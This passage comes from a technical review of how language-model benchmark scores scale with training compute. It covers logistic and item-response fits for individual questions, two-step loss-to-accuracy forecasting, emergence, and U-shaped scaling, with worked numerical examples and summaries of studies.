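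They then let the slope differ between periods. It rose from 0.64 per tenfold increase in compute in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of more than 80%, so it does not show that discrimination stayed constant.

The size of the shift is close to what earlier work on loss would suggest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves roughly every eight months. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so at that rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 5 and 6.

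The drift varies by ability. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold gain rather than the 7.5-fold one. Recall of obscure facts showed no significant drift. Li concludes that developers have learned to use parameters more efficiently for language and procedures, but not for storing facts.

### The upper boundary of scores

Zhang and colleagues describe the best that developers can reliably achieve with a given amount of training compute, rather than what a typical model achieves. Their curve is the 98th percentile of scores among models whose base model was trained with that much compute. It is a logistic function of log compute with an adjustable floor and ceiling. The fitting procedure penalises a point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below, which places the curve near the top of the data.

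They chose a high percentile over the maximum because single results can be misleading. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model on the same base scored 36%. Fitting the curve to the maximum would mean taking that 83% as what a small model can do, although it may reflect training on the test itself.

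A percentile curve is also useful for measuring steepness because scatter between models does not flatten it. Suppose again that all models have discrimination a but different midpoints. At any scale, the model at the 98th percentile of scores is also at the 98th percentile of efficiency, so the boundary is a single curve with the same a, shifted to a smaller scale. If the midpoints scatter by a typical factor of 3, the boundary would reach its midpoint at about a tenth of the middle model's scale. This holds only if the scatter is equally wide at every scale, which is not guaranteed when some base models have hundreds of tuned versions and others only a few.

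Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. They divided the leaderboard results into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a logistic boundary to one period and checked how many models in the next exceeded it. On average, the share of models below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The logistic shape is adequate, but accounting for compute reduced the error only moderately.

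For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took, the fitted boundaries are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Did the boundary stay put? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following formatting instructions) | 83% | Rose at first |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | Rose |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Yes |
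| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the error in coverage stayed within two percentage points from each period to the next. But most periods were only three months long. At the rate of progress that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a score near 50% would rise by less than three points in that time, so this check could easily miss a steady drift. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test on about 2,400 newer models that were not on the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. Except in mathematics, the old boundaries still lay above nearly all of these models' scores. Average scores may have risen under a fixed boundary as ordinary models caught up with what the best ones could already do, which would reconcile this result with the drift in MMLU-Pro.

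On MATH Level 5, the boundary moved up mainly at high compute and changed little for models trained with little compute. The change looks much larger when plotted against parameter count. In a separate fit with size and date as predictors, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. This is partly because models came to be trained for longer, which increased the training compute used at a given size. A task's difficulty can therefore stay fairly stable when measured in compute while falling quickly when measured in parameters.

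The same fit suggests that the boundary also became steeper. The slope per unit of log parameters rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Even a slope of 0.76 is gentle. If the logarithm is natural, going from 10% to 90% takes a more than 300-fold increase in parameters. Some of the steepening on MMLU-Pro comes from the formula, which does not account for guessing. Guessing among ten options earns about 10%, and near that floor the unadjusted log-odds barely change. A curve with constant discrimination would therefore appear about 2.4 times as steep at a score of 52% as at 15%. MATH Level 5 requires written answers that are hard to guess, so its threefold increase is better evidence of a real change in discrimination, though it rests on one comparison between early and late models.

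## Fitting a curve to every question: 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions

Kearns fitted one curve to each task, which assumed that all of a task's questions were equally hard. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues dropped that assumption and fitted a separate curve to each of 37,682 questions. They used answers from 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They proposed this method as an alternative to the usual way of forecasting benchmark scores, which treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses loss to measure ability.

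### From compute to loss to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the two-step method to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 language models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for about 1% of the targets' combined compute. The first step predicts the loss on the text of the correct answers:

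L = E + A/N^g + B/D^h

Here N is parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants for each benchmark. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with a logistic curve. In the notation used here, ability is θ = −L, and the curve is

P = c + (P_max − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The fit estimates the floor c and the ceiling P_max from the data, whereas the three-parameter model of test theory has a ceiling of 1.

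The forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both targets on four benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations). Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, with a relative error of about 17%.

A curve that is logistic in loss is not logistic in log compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the first step can be simplified to L = E + A/C^g, and ability then rises by g(L − E) per unit of ln C. This rate shrinks as the loss approaches its floor E, so the benchmark curve flattens at high compute. Accuracy levels off at its value for L = E, and that value may be well below P_max.

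Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than going through loss. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with errors of more than 30 points when they skipped the intermediate step. The disagreement is probably due to the number of adjustable constants in the direct formulas. Bhagia and colleagues merged both steps into one formula with seven constants, while Krajewski and colleagues used a formula with two. The two-step method can also fit its second curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, which leaves only the first curve to be fitted to the 16 finished models.

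The answer format also affected whether small models showed any ability. Bhagia and colleagues counted the option whose text had the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. When they instead listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter, models stayed at chance until they had several billion parameters. The letter format therefore requires an additional skill that small models lack, so a benchmark that uses it can have a much larger midpoint size for the same questions.

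### Doubts about the link between loss and accuracy

The second step works only if accuracy follows loss in a regular way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models in 2024. Scores improved predictably on only 18 tasks (39%), meaning that they lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose in an S-curve or changed direction, and on some tasks larger models did worse.

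The 39% figure counts only tasks that fit a straight line, so it understates how many tasks a logistic curve could describe. Lourie and colleagues counted S-curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. That is fair for forecasting, since a flat start gives little indication of where the rise will come, but the two-step method assumes an S-curve.

More seriously, the pattern can change with details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scores rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved cleanly in another set of models. The two experiments used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, had a visible trend in the first set of models but not in the second, which covered too narrow a range of losses.

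The text used to measure loss matters too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to reach good scores on a conversation task sooner than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on code, the order reversed. General loss is therefore an unreliable ability scale for comparing models with different training data. Bhagia and colleagues avoid this particular problem by measuring loss on the benchmark's own answers.

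### Twenty-five data mixtures and 14 sizes

Truong and colleagues took their models from *DataDecide*, a public collection that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built to study how developers should choose training data. It covers 25 data mixtures, made by filtering and combining well-known collections of web text and other sources. Each mixture has models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The models share a training recipe, which makes this a much cleaner experiment than a public leaderboard, where architecture, data and tuning all vary at once.

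Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. Because this ratio is fixed, the slope per unit of ln N is again twice the slope per unit of ln C. Compute varies by a factor of about 80,000.

Magnusson and colleagues compare ways to predict which data mixture will give the best 1-billion-parameter model. They measure success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures for which a method correctly picks the better one. Guessing would score 50%. Training a 150-million-parameter model on each mixture and ranking the results scores about 80%. None of the eight curve-fitting variants they tried, most of them two-step, gave better decisions than this simple ranking for the same compute.

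It is hard to fit curves to results from models this small. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million or more parameters, using many combinations of learning rate and other settings. When they tried 16 combinations per size, the best results were too erratic to show how loss depends on scale, but with 256 the relationship was clear and accurate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

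Magnusson and colleagues used a published rule to choose one combination for each model size. If that rule leaves the smallest models furthest from their best performance, ability will appear to rise faster with size than it would among well-tuned models.

### From 50 questions to a benchmark curve

The method of Truong and colleagues has four stages:

1. *Calibrate the questions.* Checkpoints from five randomly chosen mixtures answer every question, and the fit estimates each question's difficulty b and discrimination a.
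2. *Measure the new models.* For each model trained on one of the other 20 mixtures, an algorithm picks the question that would be most informative given the current estimate of ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. It stops after 50 questions per benchmark.
3. *Relate ability to compute.* For each mixture, they fit a straight line, θ = k ln C + m, to the finished models and extend it to the target size.
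4. *Rebuild the benchmark.* They put the predicted ability into every question's curve and average the results.

For a benchmark with q questions, the predicted score is

P = (1/q) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(k ln C + m − bⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the questions, and aⱼ and bⱼ belong to question j. Data mixtures differ only in k and m, which affect each question's slope and midpoint just as they did for model families. A mixture with a low m and a high k will look poor in small experiments and overtake its rivals later, which a ranking at one small size would miss.

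A model of this kind greatly reduces the evaluation needed. Without one, every checkpoint has to answer every question, which fills a table of about 249 million entries. Truong and colleagues put the reduction at 99.9%, based on using 50 questions instead of all 37,682. Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks would be 500, a reduction of 98.7%.

The straight line fits on all ten benchmarks. The two-step method can also fit well over the sizes tested, but the two could diverge considerably for much larger models. In the two-step method, ability stops rising because loss has a floor, whereas on a straight line it rises forever and every question with a positive discrimination is eventually solved.

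### Why use the probability of the right answer?

Test theory normally works with answers marked right or wrong. Truong and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for the text's length, which contains much more information. Suppose that a = 1 and the model is at the question's midpoint, where the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25. If the observed probability is accurate to within 0.01, the model's ability can be estimated to within 0.04. The same precision would take about 2,500 independent right-or-wrong answers to questions of that difficulty.

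They assume that each of these probabilities is drawn from a beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. The distribution's mean is the height of the logistic curve, and another parameter sets how tightly the observations cluster around that mean.

They compared the two approaches on simulated data with 100 questions. When they estimated only the difficulties, probabilities from two simulated test-takers were enough to recover them almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. Estimating discriminations as well was harder, and the typical error with probabilities was still as much as 0.7, on a scale where the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. These results are a best case, because the simulated answers came from the same logistic model that the researchers then fitted.

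The curve is more precise, but it now describes the probability the model assigns to the right answer rather than its success on the question. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this probability can rise smoothly while accuracy is erratic or flat. A gradual curve for the probability is therefore only weak evidence that the model's success also rises gradually.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to right-or-wrong answers, because the curves have no chance level and so fall towards zero for weak models. That is reasonable for the probability of a particular piece of text, but with right-or-wrong answers the curve has to flatten or shift left to accommodate lucky guesses.

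### Which mixture will win?

Truong and colleagues compared six forecasting methods: the two-step method, and item-response fits with and without a separate discrimination for each question, each applied to both right-or-wrong answers and probabilities. They averaged the results over five random choices of calibration mixtures.

On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the item-response fits to probabilities made about as many correct decisions as the two-step method applied to probabilities, and both beat the methods that used right-or-wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science), PIQA and Social IQa, the item-response fits to probabilities were the best of the six methods. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

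This is good evidence that the method gets a lot of information from few questions. It is weaker evidence that training a series of models and extrapolating is worthwhile, because the six methods did not include ranking the mixtures at one small size, which had matched or beaten every curve-fitting method in the original study. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a competing method. It ranked the same 25 mixtures by how well small models predict the words of expert-written solutions, and matched direct benchmark testing with about 10,000 times less compute.

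Decision accuracy is also weak evidence about the shape of the curves. All the mixtures share the same calibrated questions, so the one with the highest predicted ability gets the highest predicted score, as long as the benchmark curve rises. The ranking would be the same if every question's curve were a step, a logistic or a double exponential, so decision accuracy depends only on whether the straight line predicts the order of abilities correctly.

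### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

A better test of the curves is whether ability measured on some questions predicts performance on others. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy part and a hard part by the average probability the checkpoints gave to the right answers. They estimated each model's ability from the easy questions alone, then used the hard questions' calibrated curves to predict how performance on the hard part would rise with compute. On most benchmarks, the predictions were close to the measured performance. Ability measured on ARC-Easy also predicted how performance on ARC-Challenge would rise with compute, and ability estimates from the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99.

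This could matter for emergence. Suppose, for example, that ability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a hard question has a = 2 and b = 2. A model with an ability of 0 solves it 1.8% of the time, which a short test would not distinguish from zero. The rate is 12% with 10 times the compute and 50% with 100 times. A capability would seem to appear if we looked only at scores on such questions, but we could have predicted roughly when by tracking the model's ability on easier ones.

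However, that forecaster would already need to know the hard question's difficulty. Truong and colleagues split the data by mixture and not by model size, so their difficulty estimates came from other models that had answered the same hard questions, including models of the target size. They showed that one model's results on easy questions predict its results on hard ones whose curves are known, but they did not forecast when a capability that no model yet had would appear.

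The result also depends on easy and hard questions drawing on the same ability. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are a favourable case because both are sets of school science questions. Truong and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between abilities before transferring an estimate between benchmarks that were not designed to measure the same thing.

### BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to questions that are too similar. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, against 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. Discrimination also varied little, with standard deviations of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.61 in the same order. They argue that such similar questions provide little information about which model is more able.

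Similar difficulty can't fully explain the low, flat information curves that Truong and colleagues found for BoolQ and HellaSwag, and low discrimination is the more likely cause. With right-or-wrong answers, the information that a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of a²/4 when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. Fifty identical questions at that difficulty would measure ability to within about 0.28 if a = 1, and to within 0.09 if a = 3. Low discrimination therefore reduces precision even when difficulty matches ability, while uniform difficulty is a problem only when the questions are too easy or too hard for the models.

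The BoolQ questions may look uniform because only small models were tested. Magnusson and colleagues note that BoolQ was the only one of the ten benchmarks on which their models did not achieve meaningful performance. If nearly every checkpoint is on the flat part of every curve, the questions will look alike, however much their true difficulties differ. Lourie and colleagues saw a clear trend over a wider range of losses, which supports this explanation. If it is right, these models were too small to show the ability that BoolQ tests, and the fit could not have located its midpoint.

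The item-response method's failure on HellaSwag is harder to explain. Truong and colleagues describe the benchmark as extremely noisy, yet Bhagia and colleagues found that it varied less between neighbouring checkpoints than any other benchmark they examined, and forecast scores on it to within 2 points. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the answers to predict the better of two mixtures on HellaSwag more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the target compute. The benchmark therefore contains a usable signal, at least when a model answers all the questions. HellaSwag is one of the largest of the ten benchmarks, so averaging removes much of the noise in individual questions. Averaging over a sample of 50 would remove much less, which may be why the method failed.

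### How questions make a benchmark curve

Fitting every question separately makes it possible to work out how steep a benchmark should be. In the next table, three questions have the same high discrimination, a = 4, but different difficulties:

| Ability θ | Question with b = −1 | Question with b = 0 | Question with b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| −1 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 17% |
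| 0 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

As ability rises from −1 to 1, the middle question goes from almost never solved to almost always solved, while the average rises only from 17% to 83%.

For a large benchmark, suppose that every question has discrimination a and that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The benchmark score is the average of the logistic curve over this distribution. The average has no exact formula, and the usual series expansions converge very slowly, which is why Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, develops approximations and checks them by simulation. A simple approximation starts by replacing the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve Φ:

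1 / (1 + exp(−x)) ≈ Φ(x√(π/8))

The factor √(π/8) gives both curves the same slope, 1/4, at x = 0. By definition, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is less than t. The chance of solving a question of difficulty b is then the probability that Z is less than a√(π/8)(θ − b), which is the same as the probability that

b + Z√(8/π)/a < θ

For a question picked at random from the benchmark, b is also a normal variable. The left side is therefore the sum of two independent normal variables, which is itself normal, with mean μ and variance s² + 8/(πa²). The probability that it is less than θ is

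P ≈ Φ((θ − μ) / √(s² + 8/(πa²)))

Converting back to a logistic curve gives the benchmark's discrimination:

a_benchmark ≈ a / √(1 + πa²s²/8)

With a = 4 and s = 1, this is 4/√7.28, or about 1.5. Numerical integration gives a midpoint slope equivalent to 1.46, so the approximation is good. The constant π/8 is 0.393. The 0.346 used earlier for pooled model families comes from matching the two curves over their whole range instead of at the midpoint, and would give 1.56 here. If ability is ln N, each question goes from 10% to 90% over a threefold increase in model size, while the benchmark takes a 19-fold increase, so sharp transitions on individual questions produce a gradual rise in the benchmark score.

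As with pooled model families, the spread limits the benchmark's discrimination, here to √(8/π)/s, or about 1.6/s, even if every question is a perfect step. In the data of Krajewski and colleagues, the benchmark average for GSM8K had a discrimination of about 1 per unit of ln N. That average could come entirely from step-like questions whose midpoint sizes typically differed from the median by a factor of five, or equally from questions with a = 1 and identical difficulties.

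Although a gradual rise in a benchmark is poor evidence that its questions rise gradually, a sharp rise is good evidence that they rise sharply. If a benchmark has a discrimination of 3, its questions must be at least that steep on average, and their difficulties must be close together, with s no more than about 0.53. If ability is ln N, that means about two thirds of the questions have midpoint sizes within a factor of 1.7 of the median.

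The amount of flattening depends on the product of a and s, which stays the same if the ability scale is stretched. With the standard deviation of 0.55 that Truong and colleagues estimated for ARC-Challenge, questions with a = 1 would give a benchmark discrimination of 0.94, which is only slightly lower. Questions with a = 4 would give 2.3. The spread of difficulties therefore matters much only when the individual curves are steep. On BoolQ, with a standard deviation of 0.19, even a = 4 would fall only to 3.6.

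The derivation also assumes that difficulties are normally distributed. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the benchmark curve can rise, level off and rise again, and no single logistic curve will fit. If each question's curve is a step, the benchmark curve is the share of questions with difficulty below θ. That share follows the double exponential if the difficulties have a Gumbel distribution, an asymmetric bell curve with a long tail of hard questions. Krajewski and colleagues leave open whether a mixture of item difficulties explains why their formula works.

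Grouping the questions is a compromise between fitting one curve to a benchmark and fitting thousands. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a method of training a series of models of increasing size, recording how each question's score changes along the series, and clustering the questions whose scores change in similar ways. Each cluster is more uniform than the benchmark, so a single curve is more likely to fit it. By the formula above, a cluster's curve should be steeper than the whole benchmark's and closer to those of its questions.

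### No models above 1 billion parameters

All the models in the pre-training experiment have about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method further by also using their small models to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model, although with larger errors. Many of the best-known examples of emergence, including three-digit addition in GPT-3, have midpoints well above 1 billion parameters. Results from public models suggest that the straight line between ability and log compute may continue to those sizes, but the item-response curves for individual questions have not been checked there.

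Truong and colleagues also tested 12 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 120 questions from mathematics competitions and general-knowledge benchmarks. They drew up to 2,500 answers per question, so P here is an actual success rate. They used eight models to calibrate the questions. For the other four, they used 50 answers per question to predict how the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, and these predictions were usually more accurate than the standard calculation from the same answers. But the models came from several families, and the experiment did not relate their abilities to size or compute. They also removed questions with extremely low success rates, where a new capability would be just beginning to appear.

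The method also needs models that have already answered the questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks, and that difficulties estimated with one prompt or answer format may not apply to another. A new benchmark has to be calibrated before the method saves anything. In the data-mixture experiment, calibration meant training models on five mixtures, up to the full target size, and testing them.

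Calibration is least reliable for the hardest questions. If every available model gives the right answer a tiny probability, the estimate of the midpoint relies on the lower tail, where the logistic and the double exponential differ most. The estimated difficulty of a question that no model can yet solve therefore depends largely on the assumed curve.

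## Questions on which accuracy falls before it rises

The logistic and the double exponential have different lower tails, but in both, accuracy never falls as ability rises. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found exceptions on some tasks when they grouped questions by difficulty. They compared publicly available models by training compute on multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, on which performance seems to improve suddenly at a certain scale. They measured a question's difficulty by the models' average performance on it, and scored each group of questions with a version of the Brier score.

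On hard questions, performance fell and then rose as models grew, which Wu and Lo call U-shaped scaling. On easy questions, it rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The two trends initially offset each other, so the overall task score stagnated. The score began to rise at roughly the scale where performance on easy questions stopped falling.

### How two moving groups make a flat line

Take an invented task with equal numbers of easy and hard four-option questions:

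| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| 30 | 36% | 16% | 26% |
| 100 | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| 300 | 70% | 40% | 55% |

Across the first four models, the two groups' scores move in opposite directions by 4 to 6 points at each step, so the whole-task score stays at 26%. After that, both groups rise. After correction for guessing, the slope of the whole-task curve per unit of ln C is zero up to a compute of 30, about 2.3 over the next step and about 1 over the last. Anyone who saw only the final column would conclude that the ability was absent in the first four models and then appeared.

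Cancellation explains the flat start but not the steep rise that follows, which has to come from the groups themselves. In this example, they gain 10 to 20 points per step at the end.

### Why hard questions dip

Wu and Lo's explanation for the hard questions draws on earlier work about tasks that larger models do worse on. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, in which 11 of 99 submissions won prizes. One winner, NeQA, consists of ordinary questions with "not" inserted after "is". A model that overlooks the "not" answers the original question, so the better it is at ordinary questions, the more often it is wrong.

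Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tried the 11 tasks on four PaLM models with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task". In their account, small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and so answer wrongly, while large models can ignore it.

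Two ordinary logistic curves are enough to produce this dip. Let P_true be the probability that a model can do the true task and P_dist the probability that it can do the distractor task. Assume that these are independent, that a model able to do only the distractor task is always wrong, and that a model able to do neither guesses. Then

P = P_true + c(1 − P_true)(1 − P_dist)

In the next table, c is 0.25 and both curves have a discrimination of 1. The midpoint size is 1 billion parameters for the distractor task and 100 billion for the true task.

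| Parameters | Can do the distractor task | Can do the true task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 1% | 13% |
| 10 billion | 91% | 9% | 11% |
| 100 billion | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9% | 91% | 91% |

Both underlying abilities grow very gradually, and neither ever declines.

Wei, Kim and colleagues called their distractor hypothesis speculative and did not test it. The hypothesis is also easy to apply after the fact. They named a possible distractor for all 11 tasks, whereas McKenzie and colleagues attributed only four to distractors and explained the rest by memorised text, imitation of faulty reasoning or misleading examples in the prompt. With four model sizes, an upturn can depend on the largest model alone. On several of the U-shaped tasks, that model still did no better than the smallest.

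Whether accuracy dips as models grow depends on the prompt as well as the question, as does the midpoint of GPT-3's curve for three-digit addition. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy became U-shaped on three of the four tasks where it had kept falling, and flat on the fourth. When the example also showed its reasoning, accuracy on the negated questions rose steadily with model size.

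*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models favour particular wrong answers at particular levels of ability. Fei and colleagues fitted a separate curve to every answer option of 31,554 questions, using 189 models with at least 70 million parameters. On one science question whose correct answer is the Sun, models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn. The paper calls a wrong option informative if it is the single most likely answer at some level of ability, and many recent benchmarks average more than one such option per question. This supports the middle stage of the distractor account, but for accuracy to dip, weaker models must also score higher by guessing than models with partial knowledge do.

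### Could the sorting create the pattern?

Grouping questions by the models' own scores can produce opposite trends on easy and hard questions even if medium-sized models have learned nothing about the task. Suppose the smallest models guess at random on 100 four-option questions, medium-sized models all choose the most familiar-looking option, which is right on 25 questions, and the largest models know every answer. Sorting by average score puts those 25 questions in the easy group and the other 75 in the hard group. From small to medium models, accuracy rises from 25% to 100% on the easy questions and falls from 25% to 0% on the hard ones, while overall accuracy stays at 25%.

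The cancellation is exact because a habit unrelated to the right answers scores at chance overall. If somewhat larger models drop the habit before they know the answers, accuracy on the easy questions falls back, producing the inverted U. This explanation is close to the distractor account, but here "easy" and "hard" mean only that the shared habit happened to be right or wrong. Sorting the questions by human ratings of difficulty would help separate the two explanations. The opposing trends should mostly disappear if the familiar option is right equally often in both groups, and remain if difficult questions have more tempting wrong options.

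Du and colleagues pointed out that the Brier score penalises a confident wrong answer more heavily than an even guess, so performance on hard questions can also get worse simply because models become more confident. Fei and colleagues give each model a separate parameter for how concentrated its probabilities are, to avoid counting confidence as ability.

### What a fitted discrimination means when the curve turns

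A logistic curve has one discrimination, so its value for a U-shaped question depends on which models took the test. For the question in the distractor table, take a two-parameter curve (c = 0) through the smallest and largest models in a range:

- from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, a ≈ −0.19
- from 10 billion to 1 trillion, a ≈ 0.95
- from 100 million to 1 trillion, a ≈ 0.38

A negative value of a would suggest that accuracy falls as models get larger, and the overall value would suggest a slow but steady gain. A value near zero could mean that performance is flat or that a fall and a rise cancel out. Fixing c at 0.25 doesn't help, because the three-parameter curve then cannot go below 25%, whatever the sign of a.

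The nominal response model, which Fei and colleagues built on, gives each option its own curve but also cannot produce accuracy that falls before it rises. In this model, the probability of option k at ability θ is proportional to exp(a_k θ + w_k), where w_k is the option's baseline appeal. The slope of the correct option's log-probability is its own a minus the average a of all options, weighted by their current probabilities. That average can only grow with ability, because raising θ shifts probability toward options with higher a. The slope can therefore change sign only from positive to negative, so the model allows an inverted U but not a U.

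Fei and colleagues add a guessing mode that takes over when a question is too hard for a model, which allows the accuracy curve to fall before it rises. But removing that mode reduced how accurately they predicted right and wrong answers only from 83.95% to 83.80%. Dips may be rare in their data, or their other parameters may account for them.

Negative discrimination, which means that abler test-takers do worse on a question, is often just the result of a wrong answer key. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that test theorists call such questions "abstruse". In experiments with simple classifiers, *β³-IRT* (2019) found that most items with negative discrimination had incorrect labels, and that no items had negative discrimination when the labels were clean.

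Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions that the most able models fail, using seven benchmarks and 114 models. For each question they compared a curve with a ceiling of 1 to a curve with a ceiling of 0, on which the most able models would always fail. The second curve fitted better on 874 of 19,164 questions, or about 5%. Of these 874, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, and 95% of the 200 strongest cases were mislabelled. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because strong language models also judged which labels were wrong.

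Mislabelled questions would tend to collect in Wu and Lo's hard group and pull its scores down as models improve. But they can't explain the recovery, because a more able model's answers would still not match a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel's count is also weak evidence about how common U-shapes are, since the rising curve may well be the better fit for a question that the best models have learned to answer.

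### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to make forecasts. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, works as follows:

1. *Slice the task.* Group its questions by difficulty.
2. *Fit the groups separately.* Use only models below the emergence threshold, and fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones.
3. *Extend both curves* to larger scales.
4. *Combine the forecasts.* The point where the combined curve starts to climb is the predicted threshold, and its height beyond that point is the predicted performance.

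Wu and Lo report that the method captured the sharp rise well. Scores on the whole task show very little sign of the rise before it happens. In the invented task above, the first four models all score 26%, so a sigmoid fitted to those scores would forecast 26% for the largest model, which scores 55%.

But splitting the questions does not add information by itself. If both groups get polynomials of the same degree, fitted by least squares, the average of the two forecasts is exactly the forecast from the average. Fitting quadratics to the first four models, and treating the steps in log compute as equal, gives these results:

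| Training compute | Hard: forecast (true) | Easy: forecast (true) | Whole task: forecast (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% (26%) | 29% (50%) | 26% (38%) |
| 300 | 36% (40%) | 16% (70%) | 26% (55%) |

The forecast for the hard questions is good because a quadratic is roughly the right shape, but the forecast for the easy questions fails because their true curve turns twice. A successful forecast therefore needs a curve with an extra bend for the easy questions, and enough data to locate that bend. Wu and Lo found that it comes at about the scale where performance on the whole task starts to improve, which leaves little time for a warning.

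The forecast for the hard questions is also fragile. Without the fourth model, whose score is the first sign of recovery, the quadratic predicts 12% for the largest model instead of 36%. A forecaster working below the threshold also has to sort the questions using models that score near chance, so some of the sorting will reflect luck.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* describes a later method that groups questions into clusters and discards those without a reliable upward trend in accuracy. ByteDance researchers used eight models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same series. They fitted each remaining cluster with a double exponential that had an adjustable floor and ceiling, then converted the forecast for those questions into one for the whole benchmark. The average error over eight benchmarks was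 1.55 percentage points, compared with 3.10 for the best method that fitted one curve to each benchmark. The comparison did not include Slice-and-Sandwich.

Part of this accuracy came from outside information, because the researchers calibrated the conversion on existing models up to the size of Qwen2-72B. Without the conversion, and with simpler clustering, the average error was 2.24 points. The share of questions they could keep ranged from 53% on BIG-Bench Hard to 94% on MMLU-Pro. Discarding questions is sensible for forecasting a total, but it leaves no prediction of when the discarded ones will improve.

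### Outside multiple choice

The ByteDance researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each model, and for most questions the success rate rose steadily with model size. Wu and Lo scored the probabilities of listed options rather than generated answers, so the two results do not conflict. In the formula for the distractor task, setting c to zero removes the dip and leaves P = P_true. A tempting wrong answer can lower a model's score only if the model would otherwise sometimes guess right, so such dips should occur mostly on questions with few possible answers.

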